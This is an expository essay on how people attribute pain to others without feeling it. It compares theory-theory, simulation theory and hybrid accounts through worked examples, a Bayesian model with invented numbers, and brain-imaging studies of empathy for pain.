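# Attributing pain without feeling it: theory-based and hybrid accounts

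## What it takes to know that someone else is in pain

Pain attribution is judging that another being is in pain and how bad the pain is. People do it every day, mostly without effort. A woman on her way down to a station platform sees a stranger miss the last step, land on the side of his foot and grab the handrail with his eyes shut. She knows at once that his ankle hurts, and she would guess that it hurts a good deal. An account of pain attribution should explain what produced her judgement, given that she cannot feel his ankle and may or may not have winced.

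One answer is that she inferred the stranger's pain from what she already knew, perhaps without ever having put it into words: twisted joints hurt, and people in sudden pain freeze and shut their eyes. Another is that something in her responded to the fall roughly as it would have if the ankle had been hers, and she used her own state to judge his. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over these answers since the 1980s, and many of them now think that people do some of both. The woman's case does little to settle the question, because the knowledge and the response probably occur together in her. Observers who have one without the other are more useful, but learning from them requires first distinguishing several things that people ordinarily call "empathy".

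### Mindreading, resonance and the two sides of pain

Attributing pain to someone is a case of "mindreading", the philosophers' word for representing what goes on in other people's minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), you know that Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home and some at the grocery store, so you can predict that he is going to the store. Mindreading is also called "folk psychology", "mentalizing" and "theory of mind". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* makes the fair complaint that the last of these names assumes the ability rests on a theory, which is one of the points in dispute.

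Resonance is an observer's own pain-like or distressed response to another's pain. She may feel it, as a wince or a lurch in the stomach, or it may occur in her brain and muscles without her noticing. Pain attribution is the judgement that someone is in pain, whether or not the person judging feels anything. The two need separate definitions because people disagree about whether resonance has anything to do with attribution.

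In *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, the philosophers de Vignemont and Jacob (2012) start from the International Association for the Study of Pain's definition of pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with damage, or possible damage, to the body. Someone with toothache feels a sensation of a particular strength in a particular tooth, which is the sensory component, and finds it horrible, which is the affective component. The sensory component involves the back of the insula and the somatosensory cortex, which has separate areas for the hand, the foot and the mouth. The affective component involves the front of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, neither of which has such a map of the body.

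Some drugs and operations leave patients with pain that they still feel but no longer find unpleasant. The extreme case is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people still identify what they feel as pain but show none of the usual distress. De Vignemont and Jacob think that nobody finds their own pain unpleasant without feeling at least roughly where it is. On their view, though, an observer can share the unpleasantness of someone else's pain without any sense of where it hurts.

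### Five states around one needle

De Vignemont and Jacob describe a nurse injecting a vaccine into a baby's shoulder while his mother holds him and his six-year-old sister watches. They use this scene to separate states that are easy to confuse.

A baby who screams during an injection has what is called standard pain, the pain a person feels when something injures his own body. His sister, who tenses and shrinks as if the needle were about to go into her own shoulder, has contagious pain. She imagines the sensory side of the injection at the matching place on her body, and her state is about herself. Her expectation of an injection would be false if nobody then gave her one.

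The mother, by contrast, feels empathetic pain. She feels the badness of her son's pain as his, without thinking about her own shoulder, and it would make no difference to her if the needle had gone into his other arm. The nurse feels sympathy for the baby. Feeling sorry for someone is not much like being stabbed, and one can feel sorry in just the same way for someone who is jealous or angry. De Vignemont and Jacob add that a nurse who hurt along with her patients might well do her job worse.

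None of the people in the room shows the fifth state, plain pain ascription, on its own. Jacob (2015), in *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences*, discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Smith that does. Two people sit in the waiting room of a pain laboratory. The staff take one of them to a soundproofed room to give him electric shocks. The other can't see or hear what happens there, but he can still judge from what he knows of the situation that the man is in pain. Jacob points out that the person waiting can do this whether or not the thought makes him feel anything. His judgment may also be mistaken, since the staff may have numbed the man's arm or never switched the machine on.

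| State | Who has it | Must that person feel something? | Must the feeling resemble the other's pain? | Must that person judge that another is in pain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pain | The baby | Yes, pain itself | No other person involved | No |
| Contagious pain | The sister | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empathetic pain | The mother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathy | The nurse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain pain ascription | The man in the waiting room | No | No | Yes |

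The mother and the nurse both judge that the baby is in pain, but each also feels something. Without that feeling, the mother would not empathize and the nurse would not sympathize. Plain ascription, by contrast, is only a judgement. De Vignemont and Jacob argue that "experiencing pain is not necessary for believing that another is in pain", and they use vertigo as an analogy. Suppose that you get vertigo on cliff edges and I never do. I know what vertigo is, so when I see you go rigid and back away from the drop, I can conclude that you have it without feeling it myself.

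That is a good argument about what the word "judge" means, but it doesn't show that human beings can judge pain well when their own pain systems are inactive. De Vignemont and Jacob know this, and they cite evidence that suggests otherwise. Some patients who have lost the ability to feel fear or disgust can no longer recognise those emotions in faces, although they still understand what fear and disgust are. So a judgement that contains no feeling may still depend on a capacity for feeling, and whether the judgement of pain does is an empirical question.

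Writers also mean different things by "empathy". De Vignemont and Jacob define it strictly. The empathiser must have a feeling that resembles the other person's and comes from it, she must care about the other person, and having the feeling must make her aware that the other's state is its source. Lauren Wispé, in 1986, described empathy as a usually effortful attempt to understand another person accurately, which the man in the waiting room could make without feeling any distress. Martin Hoffman, in 2000, counted any feeling that fits another's situation better than one's own, so the nurse would qualify. The claim that you need empathy to recognise pain may therefore be close to a truism in Wispé's sense and false in de Vignemont and Jacob's.

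### Theory-theory and simulation theory

Theory-theory is the view that mindreading is inference from a body of mostly tacit knowledge about minds. Adam Morton coined the name in 1980 for the theory that people use a theory. The view grew out of work by Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that we grasp mental states through a folk theory picked up from our culture, and David Lewis, who argued in 1972 that everyday platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states add up to such a theory. Psychologists later took the idea more literally, as a claim about information that the brain stores and uses without our awareness, much as speakers use a grammar they could not write down. They disagree about where this information comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that children construct it as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them when predictions fail.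 Others, including Alan Leslie, hold that much of it is innate and matures in a special-purpose part of the mind. For pain, the theory would contain rules of thumb that someone could know without feeling anything, such as that injuries hurt unless something has numbed the spot, and that people protect the part that hurts.

Simulation theory began as a reaction against that picture. In 1986 Gordon, in *Folk psychology as simulation*, and Jane Heal, in "Replication and Functionalism", argued that we understand other people mainly by using our own minds as models of theirs. Alvin Goldman adopted the idea in 1989 and became its best-known defender. Stich and Nichols (1992), critics of the new view, gave a lasting comparison in *Folk Psychology*. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather, you can use aerodynamic theory, or you can build a model and see what it does. Simulationists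 think we predict other people in the second way, but without having to build a model, because our own minds already serve as one. They agree on less than their shared label suggests. Davies (1994) described them as "united by what they oppose", and Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, still presents simulation as a challenge to theory-based models. Many researchers who now work on mindreading hold a hybrid account, on which simulation and theory both play a substantial part.

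A simulationist need not believe that all mindreading involves resonance. I can work out a chess opponent's next move by asking what I would play in her position, without feeling anything in response. Pain is a special case because the obvious way to simulate it is to run one's own pain system, and running it in response to another's pain is resonance whether one feels it or not. But Heal limits simulation to reasoning, where one thought leads intelligibly to another, and thinks that we need theory to predict, say, what a drug will do to someone's mood. The way a twisted ankle causes pain seems more like a drug's effect on mood than like reasoning. So one could be a simulationist about beliefs and decisions and a theory-theorist about pain, and evidence about pain would then tell us little about the rest of mindreading.

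### Four claims about resonance

Brain scans suggest that people who judge that someone is in pain often resonate too. Suppose that they usually do. One could then make at least four different claims about this, and writers on the subject shift from one to another.

1. Resonance accompanies attribution: when people attribute pain, they also resonate.
2. Resonance causes attribution: the response helps to bring the judgement about.
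3. Resonance is necessary for attribution: without the response, nobody could make the judgement.
4. Resonance constitutes attribution: to resonate with someone's pain already is to represent that person as being in pain.

The first claim is the easiest to establish, but it supports the others much less than it seems to. The woman on the station stairs may have winced and therefore judged that the ankle hurt. She may instead have judged first and winced as a result, or the sight of the bent foot may have caused the wince and the judgement separately. In 1998 Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson defined empathy in the second way, so that I empathise with you when my belief that you feel something makes me feel it too. A similar dispute concerns mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. Some critics hold that this activity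 follows the understanding of an action and does not produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing mirror neurons that correlation does not establish causation, let alone constitution.

Goldman defends the causal claim. On his account, the observer first undergoes a state like the other person's, then recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and finally judges that the other person has it. The last step needs explaining, because a feeling of mine seems to be about me rather than you. De Vignemont and Jacob conjecture that when I share the unpleasantness of your pain, my brain expects a matching sensation somewhere in my body and finds none, and this mismatch leads me to attribute the pain to you. Jacob also asks why anyone would go through something unpleasant if a plain inference would do. He answers that we ascribe pain by plain inference when we don't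 care about the sufferer and empathetically when we do. This explains what the feeling might be for, but it also implies that we can judge someone to be in pain without it.

Resonance can cause someone to judge that another person is in pain without being necessary for that judgment, just as someone who takes the bus to work every day may still be able to walk. The stronger claim, that resonance is necessary, is an old one. In 1759 Adam Smith wrote of our brother upon the rack that it is "by the imagination only that we can form any conception" of what he feels, a passage that Krishnan and colleagues quote at the start of *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. If imagining pain means running one's own pain system, Smith's claim implies that resonance is necessary. A weaker version is that an observer need not resonate now but must have felt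 pain at some time to know what the word means. Another is that anyone can judge that a crushed finger hurts, and resonance is necessary only for hard cases such as a faint grimace.

The constitutive claim is the strongest and, I think most philosophers would agree, the hardest to believe as it stands.

Vittorio Gallese and his colleagues have argued that an observer who catches a trace of another person's disgust thereby represents that disgust. The standard objection is that representing someone as being in a state means judging that they are in it, and feeling something is not a judgement. For example, a six-year-old girl who feels strong contagious pain when her brother is hurt has not, by that alone, attributed pain to him. Gordon replies that some ways of representing another mind fall short of judgement. An observer can become the other person in imagination, as an actor becomes a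 character, and that act already represents the person's state. Gordon may be right, but pain attribution is a judgement by definition, so anyone who accepts this weaker kind of representation still has to explain how people get from there to judging that someone's ankle hurts badly.

A single observer who does not resonate, but who still judges correctly that other people are in pain and how much, would refute the claim that resonance is necessary. She would also refute the claims that resonance always accompanies attribution and that attribution always consists in resonance. She would not refute the causal claim, because other people may still use resonance to attribute pain. Similarly, a blind man who recognises his visitors by their voices shows that people don't need eyes to recognise a visitor, which is compatible with sighted people using theirs. The more careful defenders of constitution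 could also keep their view, because they claim only that resonance makes up many acts of mindreading, and she may be doing it another way.

To test the causal claim, researchers must change the resonance of ordinary observers and see whether their judgements change too. The simulationists Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft propose this kind of test for mindreading in general. To find out how much a faculty matters for a task, they suggest looking at how well people do the task when the faculty is damaged or missing. This is sensible, but simulationists have never specified how large an impairment would have to be to support their theory, so both sides can cite a small drop in performance as evidence.

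To show that someone can attribute pain without resonance, a case must also meet three conditions. The observer's judgements must be about pain and not just injury, since a person could learn which accidents other people call agonising and repeat the verdicts. The judgements must be accurate for faint and unfamiliar signs as well as for obvious ones like crushed fingers. And the resonance must really be absent, which is hard to establish. De Vignemont and Jacob discuss patients born with an insensitivity to pain, who did not flinch at pinpricks, pinching or heat. Some of them could still suffer occasionally, from migraines for instance, so they may have had a working affective component of pain to draw on when they watched someone else get hurt.

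## One injury as theory-theory, simulation and hybrid accounts explain it

A driver shuts a car door on a stranger's finger. The stranger shouts, grimaces, pulls his hand free and clamps it under his other arm. A passer-by who sees this judges at once that he is in severe pain. She has two kinds of evidence, the door shutting on his finger and his grimace, and she could have had either without the other. A friend might have told her about the door by phone, or she might have turned round only in time to see the grimace.

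### Theory-theory

On theory-theory, the passer-by applies tacit generalisations about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples for other mental states. Someone who looks towards an object with working eyes and in good conditions will, other things being equal, see it. Someone who wants a result and believes that an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to act. Laws of the same form for the finger might run like this:

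- If something crushes part of a person's body then, other things being equal, he feels strong pain there.
- If a person suddenly feels strong pain then, other things being equal, he cries out, grimaces and protects the part that hurts.
- If a drug or nerve damage has numbed the part then, other things being equal, he feels little pain there, however bad the injury.

She can use the first law to infer the man's pain from the door shutting on his finger, and the second to infer it from his shout and his face. The third is an exception to the first, and she would need many more exceptions to cover cases such as an artificial finger or a stuntman.

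Theory-theorists disagree about how she acquired these laws. On the child-scientist version, she worked them out when she was small. Gopnik and Schulz have argued that children use a general-purpose Bayesian learning mechanism to find causes in patterns of data, and they would use it for falling objects as much as for minds. A child notices that her own bumps hurt and make her cry, and that other children cry after bumps too. Then, after an injection at the dentist's, she bites her cheek and feels nothing, so she has to revise the rule. On this version, her own pains are evidence for the theory, probably some of the best she has.

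The most detailed nativist proposal is Leslie's Theory-of-Mind Mechanism, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It takes in what people do and produces descriptions with four parts: a person, an attitude such as believing or pretending, the thing the attitude concerns, and its content. When a toddler's mother talks into a banana, the mechanism produces the description that Mother is pretending, of this banana, that it is a telephone. The pain of a crushed finger fits this format badly, because it isn't an attitude with a content in the way that pretence is. A nativist about pain would have to add something, perhaps an inborn sensitivity to cries and grimaces. But if the core knowledge of pain is innate, a child who has never been hurt should still have it, whereas such a child would have less to learn from if children learn about pain as scientists do.

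### The inference as Bayes' rule

The passer-by has to combine what she knows about doors with what she knows about faces. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the ideal way to do it. For each level of pain that the stranger might be in:

P(pain | event, face) = P(face | pain, event) × P(pain | event) ÷ P(face | event)

The upright bar means "given". The last term is the same for every level of pain, so she can ignore it while comparing them. Now assume that the face depends on the event only through the pain, so that once we know how much he hurts, knowing about the door wouldn't help us predict his expression. Then P(face | pain, event) is just P(face | pain), and the rule becomes:

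P(pain | event, face) ∝ P(face | pain) × P(pain | event)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how likely someone in that much pain is to make that face, and the second is how likely an accident like this one is to cause that much pain. All the numbers below are invented.

| Level of pain | Probability given the door | Probability of a grimace at this level | Product | Probability given the door and the grimace |
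|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Mild | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 8% |
| Severe | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.560 | 92% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.611. The door alone made severe pain 70% likely, and the grimace raises that to 92%. Suppose instead that his face had stayed calm, and that people look calm 90% of the time when nothing hurts, 40% in mild pain and 5% in severe pain. The probability of severe pain then falls to 19%, and mild pain becomes the best guess at 56%.

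The simplifying assumption can fail. Suppose she knows that a surgeon has just numbed the man's hand, so that before she looks at his face the probabilities of no pain, mild pain and severe pain are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If he grimaces, the rule changes these to 36%, 32% and 32%, making it more likely than not that he is in pain. That seems wrong, because the sight of a door closing on his hand might make him grimace from fright even if the hand is numb. If she allows for this by raising the probability of a grimace without pain from 0.02 to 0.30, the probability that he feels no pain rises to 89%. To combine the cues well, an observer therefore has to know what besides pain can cause a grimace.

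### How well such models fit people

Models of this kind fit people's judgements of emotion closely. In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) had observers judge how players felt in a simple gambling game. In the first experiment, they looked for the features of an outcome that observers use, such as the amount won, how far it differed from what the player could expect, and how narrowly he missed a better result. In the second, people inferred the outcome from a player's emotions. In the third, observers saw the outcome and the player's face, and in the fourth, they saw the outcome and something he said. A Bayesian model that combined the two cues predicted their judgements better than a model that used only the face or only the situation.

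In that game the players choose nothing, and the model predicts the same emotions for everyone who gets the same result. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) used a richer game from a British television show, in which two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of $100,000. If both split, they get half each; if only one steals, he takes everything; and if both steal, they get nothing. The model first infers from a player's choice what he wanted and expected. It then compares the result with those wishes and expectations, and uses the comparison to predict 20 emotions, including relief, guilt and envy. Its predictions matched those of observers only when it allowed for players who care about fairness and reputation as well as money. Houlihan and colleagues wanted to model what people believe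 about emotions, so they did not check whether the observers were right about the players.

Neither group tested judgements of pain, and a crushed finger differs considerably from a gamble. A player's disappointment depends on what he hoped for, whereas the stranger's finger hurts regardless. A model of pain attribution would therefore need a middle step about bodies instead of the one about wishes in these models. The comparison with wishes might still help to predict how angry the stranger will be with the driver.

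Even a model that fit people's judgments of pain perfectly would not show whether they use a theory or simulation. Ong and colleagues point out that an ideal-observer model describes the best conclusion from given evidence and assumptions, not the process by which people reach it. The passer-by might estimate P(pain | event) from what she knows about accidents, or by imagining the door closing on her own finger. A later review, *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018), lists hypothetical and counterfactual reasoning about emotions as work still to do. She could likewise answer a counterfactual question, such as "Would it have hurt less if he had been wearing gloves?", from a theory of padding or by imagining the gloves on.

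### Simulation as resemblance and as reuse

Simulationists consider a stored theory of pain unnecessary. The passer-by already has a system that would produce pain if the door closed on her. If she can run that system as though she were in the stranger's place, she can use the result to judge what the stranger feels, without needing a separate description of how the system works.

Simulationists have had some trouble defining "running it on his behalf". The simplest proposal is that one mental state simulates another if the two are alike in some significant respect, such as how they feel, what they cause or which part of the brain produces them. But resemblance is symmetrical, so if her wince simulates his pain because the two are alike, his pain also simulates her wince, which is absurd. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must fulfil one of its functions by resembling the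 other. Matching his pain may be a function of her response, but his pain has no corresponding function.

Susan Hurley objected that this still doesn't exclude theory-theory. A pain-like state could resemble the stranger's pain and have the function of doing so even if a large body of information about pain had produced it. She proposed defining simulation by reuse, which means running a mechanism for something other than its primary function. We reuse the visual system, for example, when we picture a face with our eyes shut. On Hurley's definition, the passer-by's state simulates the stranger's pain if his pain came from using a pain system and her state came from reusing a system of the same type. Goldman had a counterexample to that too. Adapted to this case, the passer-by might be reusing her pain system to imagine a toothache while the stranger nurses his finger, and nobody would call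 that a simulation of his pain.

Many simulationists now require both resemblance and reuse, and Goldman has come to favour a mixed definition. Heal, however, thinks that a definition of simulation shouldn't depend on whether the brain reuses one system or has two that work on exactly the same principles. If people had separate systems of this kind for their own pain and for other people's, the passer-by's response would match the stranger's pain just as well, but she would not be reusing anything. Currie and Ravenscroft reply that a single mechanism is the more economical hypothesis.

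Spaulding, in *Simulation Theory*, wants a stricter definition of simulation. A pocket calculator gets the same result as someone adding two and three in her head, but it hardly simulates her, and theorising can also resemble its target this loosely. Spaulding requires that the simulating system be of the same type as its target, resemble it in fine detail, and succeed because of that similarity. The system must also run "offline", without its usual effects on action, and work on stand-ins for the other person's states. The passer-by doesn't run to the tap and hold her finger under cold water, so her response is at least mostly offline, though this is less clear if she snatches her own hand back. The condition about success is the hardest to meet. If she would have judged the stranger's pain just as accurately without resonating, her accuracy didn't depend on the resemblance, and her resonance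 wasn't a simulation in Spaulding's sense, however much it resembled pain.

### Goldman's three stages

In Goldman's account, a person judges what someone else feels by first simulating the other's mental state, then classifying the simulated state by introspection, and finally attributing it to the other person. He counts only the attribution as mindreading proper and treats the first two stages as its causes. The stages take different forms in what he calls low-level and high-level mindreading.

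Low-level mindreading begins with mirroring. Goldman calls a mechanism a mirror mechanism if it becomes active both when someone undergoes a state herself and when she perceives a sign that another person is undergoing it. The passer-by sees the trapped finger and the grimace, and part of her own pain system responds without her choosing it and perhaps without her noticing. She then introspects this response. Introspection, as Goldman uses the word, takes a state's neural properties as input and gives the type of state as output. Here the output is "pain", and she judges that the man is in pain.

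High-level mindreading starts from what Goldman calls enactment imagination, which recreates a state instead of merely supposing that it exists. When the friend on the phone says that a door has just crushed a man's finger, the passer-by pictures the door, imagines her own finger in place of his and lets herself react. She classifies the result as pain and attributes it to the man. She also has to keep her present state out of the simulation. If she fails, she makes an egocentric error, attributing to him what she would feel herself.

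Both versions leave two questions open. The first is how bad the observer should take the pain to be. Spaulding notes that mirrored responses are weaker than the originals, so an observer who judged the pain by the strength of her own response would think a crushed finger was a minor nuisance. She has to scale it up, and it isn't obvious that she could learn by how much without knowing something about how her responses relate to other people's pain. The second is how the simulation gets its input. To predict a decision, I can feed imagined beliefs and wishes into my own decision-making system, because it normally takes beliefs and wishes as input. But the pain system normally takes signals from injured tissue, so something has to turn the sight of a door, or the word "crushed", into a suitable input. That could be a learned association or a piece of theory.

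Gordon, a simulationist who rejects judgement as the model of mindreading, would also drop the second stage. He thinks we find out what we believe by looking at the world. To find out whether I believe it is raining, I ask whether it is raining, and to find out whether you believe it, I ask the same question from your position. Peter Carruthers objected that this looks plausible for belief and hardly anything else, and pain seems to support his objection. The question about the world that corresponds to "Does his finger hurt?" would have to be something like "Is his finger crushed?", but once someone gives him an anaesthetic, his finger is still crushed and no longer hurts.

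### Where low-level mindreading stops

Goldman's distinction between low-level and high-level mindreading matters here because someone could lose mirroring and still imagine. He describes low-level mindreading as simple, primitive, automatic and mostly unconscious. High-level mindreading has one or more of three features: it concerns complex states such as beliefs, it is partly under voluntary control, and it is partly accessible to consciousness. In *Drawing the boundary between low-level and high-level mindreading*, de Vignemont (2009) finds that none of these characteristics separates the two levels, and doubts that they are two processes.

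Neither the kind of state attributed nor the brain areas involved can separate low-level from high-level mindreading. The passer-by can attribute the same pain to the man by watching him or by imagining his accident. Goldman assigns low-level mindreading to mirror areas and high-level mindreading to the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, but deliberately imagining a movement, which he counts as high-level, activates much the same areas as watching one.

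De Vignemont spends longest on whether mirroring pain is automatic. Psychologists call a process automatic if we can't control it and nothing interferes with it, like reading a word when asked only for the colour of its ink. Mirroring pain isn't automatic in this sense. In an experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues, men showed no response in pain-related brain areas to the pain of someone who had played unfairly against them, although women did. In another experiment, observers responded less when they knew that the pain was part of an effective cure. If the stranger had just jumped the taxi queue, a male passer-by might not mirror the pain in his finger at all.

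Goldman could answer that mirroring starts automatically and is then suppressed. De Vignemont replies that the observer might equally well evaluate the situation first and respond only if it seems to call for a response, and that the experiments available in 2009 were consistent with both possibilities. Pointing out that we can start imagining at will, but not mirroring, doesn't help either, because even when I choose to imagine the door closing on my finger, I don't control whether imagining it makes me feel anything.

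Goldman also thinks that mirroring is the more reliable of the two, because fewer steps can go wrong. De Vignemont suggests that a man with chronic back pain who watches someone comfortably lift a heavy box might wrongly attribute pain to them. This may not be mirroring, since lifting a box is a weak sign of pain, and it looks more like imagination. But that doubt somewhat helps her case, because it shows how hard it is to tell which process the man is using.

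De Vignemont concludes that mindreading varies by degree in how automatic, conscious and reliable it is, and doesn't divide into two kinds. Her argument succeeds against Goldman's list of marks, but it is weaker against the distinction between seeing an injury and hearing about one, which doesn't depend on deciding what is automatic. She also uses something like Goldman's distinction herself when she discusses medical practitioners who showed no mirroring of pain while they watched painful procedures. They still believed that their patients were in pain, and high-level brain areas were active, so she infers that the high level can take over from the low one.

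But if the two levels have no sharp boundary between them, a person who can't mirror pain may also be worse at imagining it. The passer-by's phone call would then help her less than Goldman's two-level account implies.

### Hybrid accounts

Hybrid accounts differ in how much they rely on theory and how much on simulation. In theory-led hybrids, such as those of Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich or of George Botterill and Peter Carruthers, tacit knowledge about minds is central and simulation supplements it. The passer-by knows that crushed fingers hurt. She may use her own reasoning to work out what the man will conclude from his situation, for instance that he needs an X-ray and shouldn't drive. Storing a theory of these inferences would be pointless, since she can make them herself.

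Goldman, Currie and Ravenscroft, and Heal all give simulation the main role in mindreading, but Currie and Ravenscroft accept that some mindreading involves no simulation. If I know that a boy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can deduce that he is happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests in simulationists' defence that simulation may have a supervisory role even here, because we notice exceptions to such rules by putting ourselves in the boy's place. This is less convincing for pain, because the exceptions to "crushed fingers hurt" are things like nerve blocks and artificial hands, which a passer-by would not discover by imagining her own healthy finger in the door.

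Goldman and Heal disagree sharply about the finger, although both are simulationists who make room for theory. Goldman treats pain, along with emotions and intentions, as one of his main examples of mirroring, and he thinks the evidence about pain supports simulation. Heal restricts simulation to rational transitions between states with content, as when someone who wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it decides to ring that restaurant.

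Like the twisted ankle, the crushed finger appears to fall outside that limit, so on Heal's view the passer-by would need theory to get from the door to the stranger's pain. One could reply that pain does have content, because it represents damage in the finger, but the step from door to pain would still be causal and not rational. The passer-by could use simulation to follow what comes next, when the stranger wants the pain to stop, believes that ice will help and looks for a shop.

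Goldman and Heal also disagree about what could refute their accounts. Goldman treats simulation theory as an empirical theory in cognitive science, while Heal has written that we can know a priori that simulation has a substantial role in our understanding of one another. A patient who judges pain perfectly well without resonance would be a problem for Goldman but not for Heal, who seems not to have claimed that simulation explains how we attribute pain.

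Luca Barlassina has proposed a hybrid account of disgust that could be extended to pain. Some patients, including people with Huntington's disease, have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, yet they attribute it normally from other visual cues. Barlassina infers that we need simulation to recognise disgust in faces but can rely on theory for the other cues. If pain worked the same way, the passer-by would get P(face | pain) from her own pain system and P(pain | event) from what she knows about doors. Someone without resonance would then be good at attributing pain when told about the injury over the phone, but bad at recognising it from the grimace.

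### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is really a form of theorizing. Suppose I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask myself what I'll do when the wind blows. My answer depends on what I know about bridges. If I believe a bridge can't carry more than its own weight, and I imagine a three-ton elephant walking onto a two-ton bridge, I will imagine the bridge collapsing. That prediction comes from my belief, and the pretence adds nothing to it. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different, and the same argument applies to pretending to have that person's crushed finger.

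Heal and Goldman replied that the passer-by is similar to the stranger but not to a bridge. People need a theory to predict what a very different system, such as a bridge, will do, but they can predict what a similar system will do by putting themselves through a similar process and seeing what happens. The passer-by need not know how nerves carry signals from a fingertip, because her own nerves will carry them, or part of her brain will respond as if they had.

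Frank Jackson answered that she must then assume that the stranger is like her, and derive this from a general principle such as "human beings are psychologically similar", which is a bit of theory. But the method can depend on a similarity that its user has never thought about, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure without representing that structure. A toddler who cries when another child falls over may be relying on a similarity between them without believing anything about it.

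I think this reply succeeds against Dennett's claim that the two views are the same. But simulation still depends on theory in a different way. The observer can run the simulation without believing that the other person is similar to her, but she has to know how they differ to correct it. If the stranger's hand is numb, the passer-by's pain system will still respond as if his hand had feeling. She can disregard the result or try to imagine a numb hand, but only if she knows that his is numb and what numbness does. The less the other being resembles her, the more she has to correct, until she relies on theory about as much as Dennett does when he imagines being a bridge.

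Spaulding describes a second way in which simulation needs help, even between people who are exactly alike. We simulate forwards when we go from a situation to a state, but when we start from a face we have to simulate backwards, trying out states until we find one that would have made us look like that. Usually several would. A blush may come from embarrassment, happiness, anger or a hot flush, and a screwed-up face may come from pain, disgust or carrying a heavy suitcase. The observer can't tell from the simulation which candidate is likeliest or when she can stop looking. Spaulding thinks that "collapse" is perhaps an exaggeration, and that the remedy is a hybrid in which simulation exchanges information with processes that don't simulate. In the Bayesian example, P(pain | event) provides the information that simulation lacks, since the passer-by saw a door and no suitcase.

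### Predictions for an observer without resonance

The accounts' predictions for an observer who lacks resonance depend on whether she has just lost it or never had it. An adult who loses it for an hour still knows everything her own injuries have taught her, but someone who has never had it may also lack that knowledge. The predictions below are inferences from the accounts as applied to the finger, and they assume that the observer can see, pay attention and reason normally.

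| Account | Resonance lost for an hour | Resonance absent since birth | Finding that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory, child-scientist version | No change | Normal where other people's behaviour and words teach enough; weaker where one's own pain is the main evidence | The temporary loss alone makes judgements worse |
| Theory-theory, nativist version | No change | Core ability normal | Poor judgement of obvious pain from birth, despite normal intelligence |
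| Mirroring as the only route to pain | No attribution | No attribution | Any accurate attribution without mirroring |
| Goldman's hybrid | Worse at judging seen injuries and faces; imagination or theory can partly make up for it | The same, and worse still if imagining pain also needs a working pain system | Normal accuracy for faint and unfamiliar signs |
| Hybrid on Barlassina's pattern | Worse with faces; normal with known events | The same | Faces and events suffer equally, or neither suffers |
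| Theory-led hybrid | Little or no change | Mostly normal | A large loss of accuracy for familiar injuries |
| Heal's hybrid | No change in recognising pain, or in working out what the person will do about it | No change from the missing resonance itself | None from bodily pain, if her claim about simulation is a priori |

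## Brain scans of people who see or are told of another's pain

Most of the evidence that people usually have resonance comes from brain scans. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate roughly how active each part of the brain is. Each volunteer sometimes received a painful stimulus and at other times saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving a similar stimulus.

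The front of the insula on both sides, the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the cerebellum responded both to the volunteer's own pain and to the other person's. The back of the insula, the somatosensory cortex and a part of the cingulate further back responded only to the volunteer's own pain. The shared responses in the insula and cingulate were stronger in people who scored higher for empathy. Singer and colleagues concluded that observers share the affective component of another's pain but not the sensory component.

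The volunteer learned of her loved one's pain only through the signal, which she understood only because the experimenters had explained it. She therefore had to understand that the other person was in pain before her insula could respond to it. Here the judgement probably came before the resonance, which is the order Sober and Wilson described and the reverse of Goldman's. The order might be different for an observer who sees the injury itself. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, a review, describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people felt a pinprick on a fingertip and also watched someone else's hand being pricked. Part of the right anterior cingulate responded to both.

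Observers who see the injured body part also show signs of the sensory component. Avenanti, Bueti and colleagues (2005), in *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Highlights the Sensorimotor Side of Empathy for Pain*, used magnetic pulses to the brain to make muscles twitch. The size of a twitch shows how ready the motor system is to move that muscle. When people watched a needle enter someone's muscle, only the same muscle in their own body twitched less. The drop was related to how they rated the sensory qualities of the other person's pain, but not to measures of emotional empathy.

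This result is closer to pain attribution than Singer's, because it connects the observer's bodily response to her judgement of what the pain is like. It is still a correlation, and the response may not be a copy of pain. *Freezing or escaping?* reports that seeing a hand in pain inhibits the motor system for the observer's corresponding hand and excites it for the opposite one, and interprets this as covert preparation to freeze and to escape. Someone who sees a needle go into a hand has reason to prepare for both, whether or not anything in her resembles the other person's pain.

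### What overlapping activity can prove

Inferring a shared pain state from an active insula requires assuming that the insula is active mainly when people are in pain. Neuroscientists call this kind of reasoning reverse inference, and Bayes' rule shows when it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active 90% of the time when someone is in pain and 50% of the time when she isn't. Activity there makes pain 64% likely if she is in pain half the time, but only 17% likely if she is in pain a tenth of the time.

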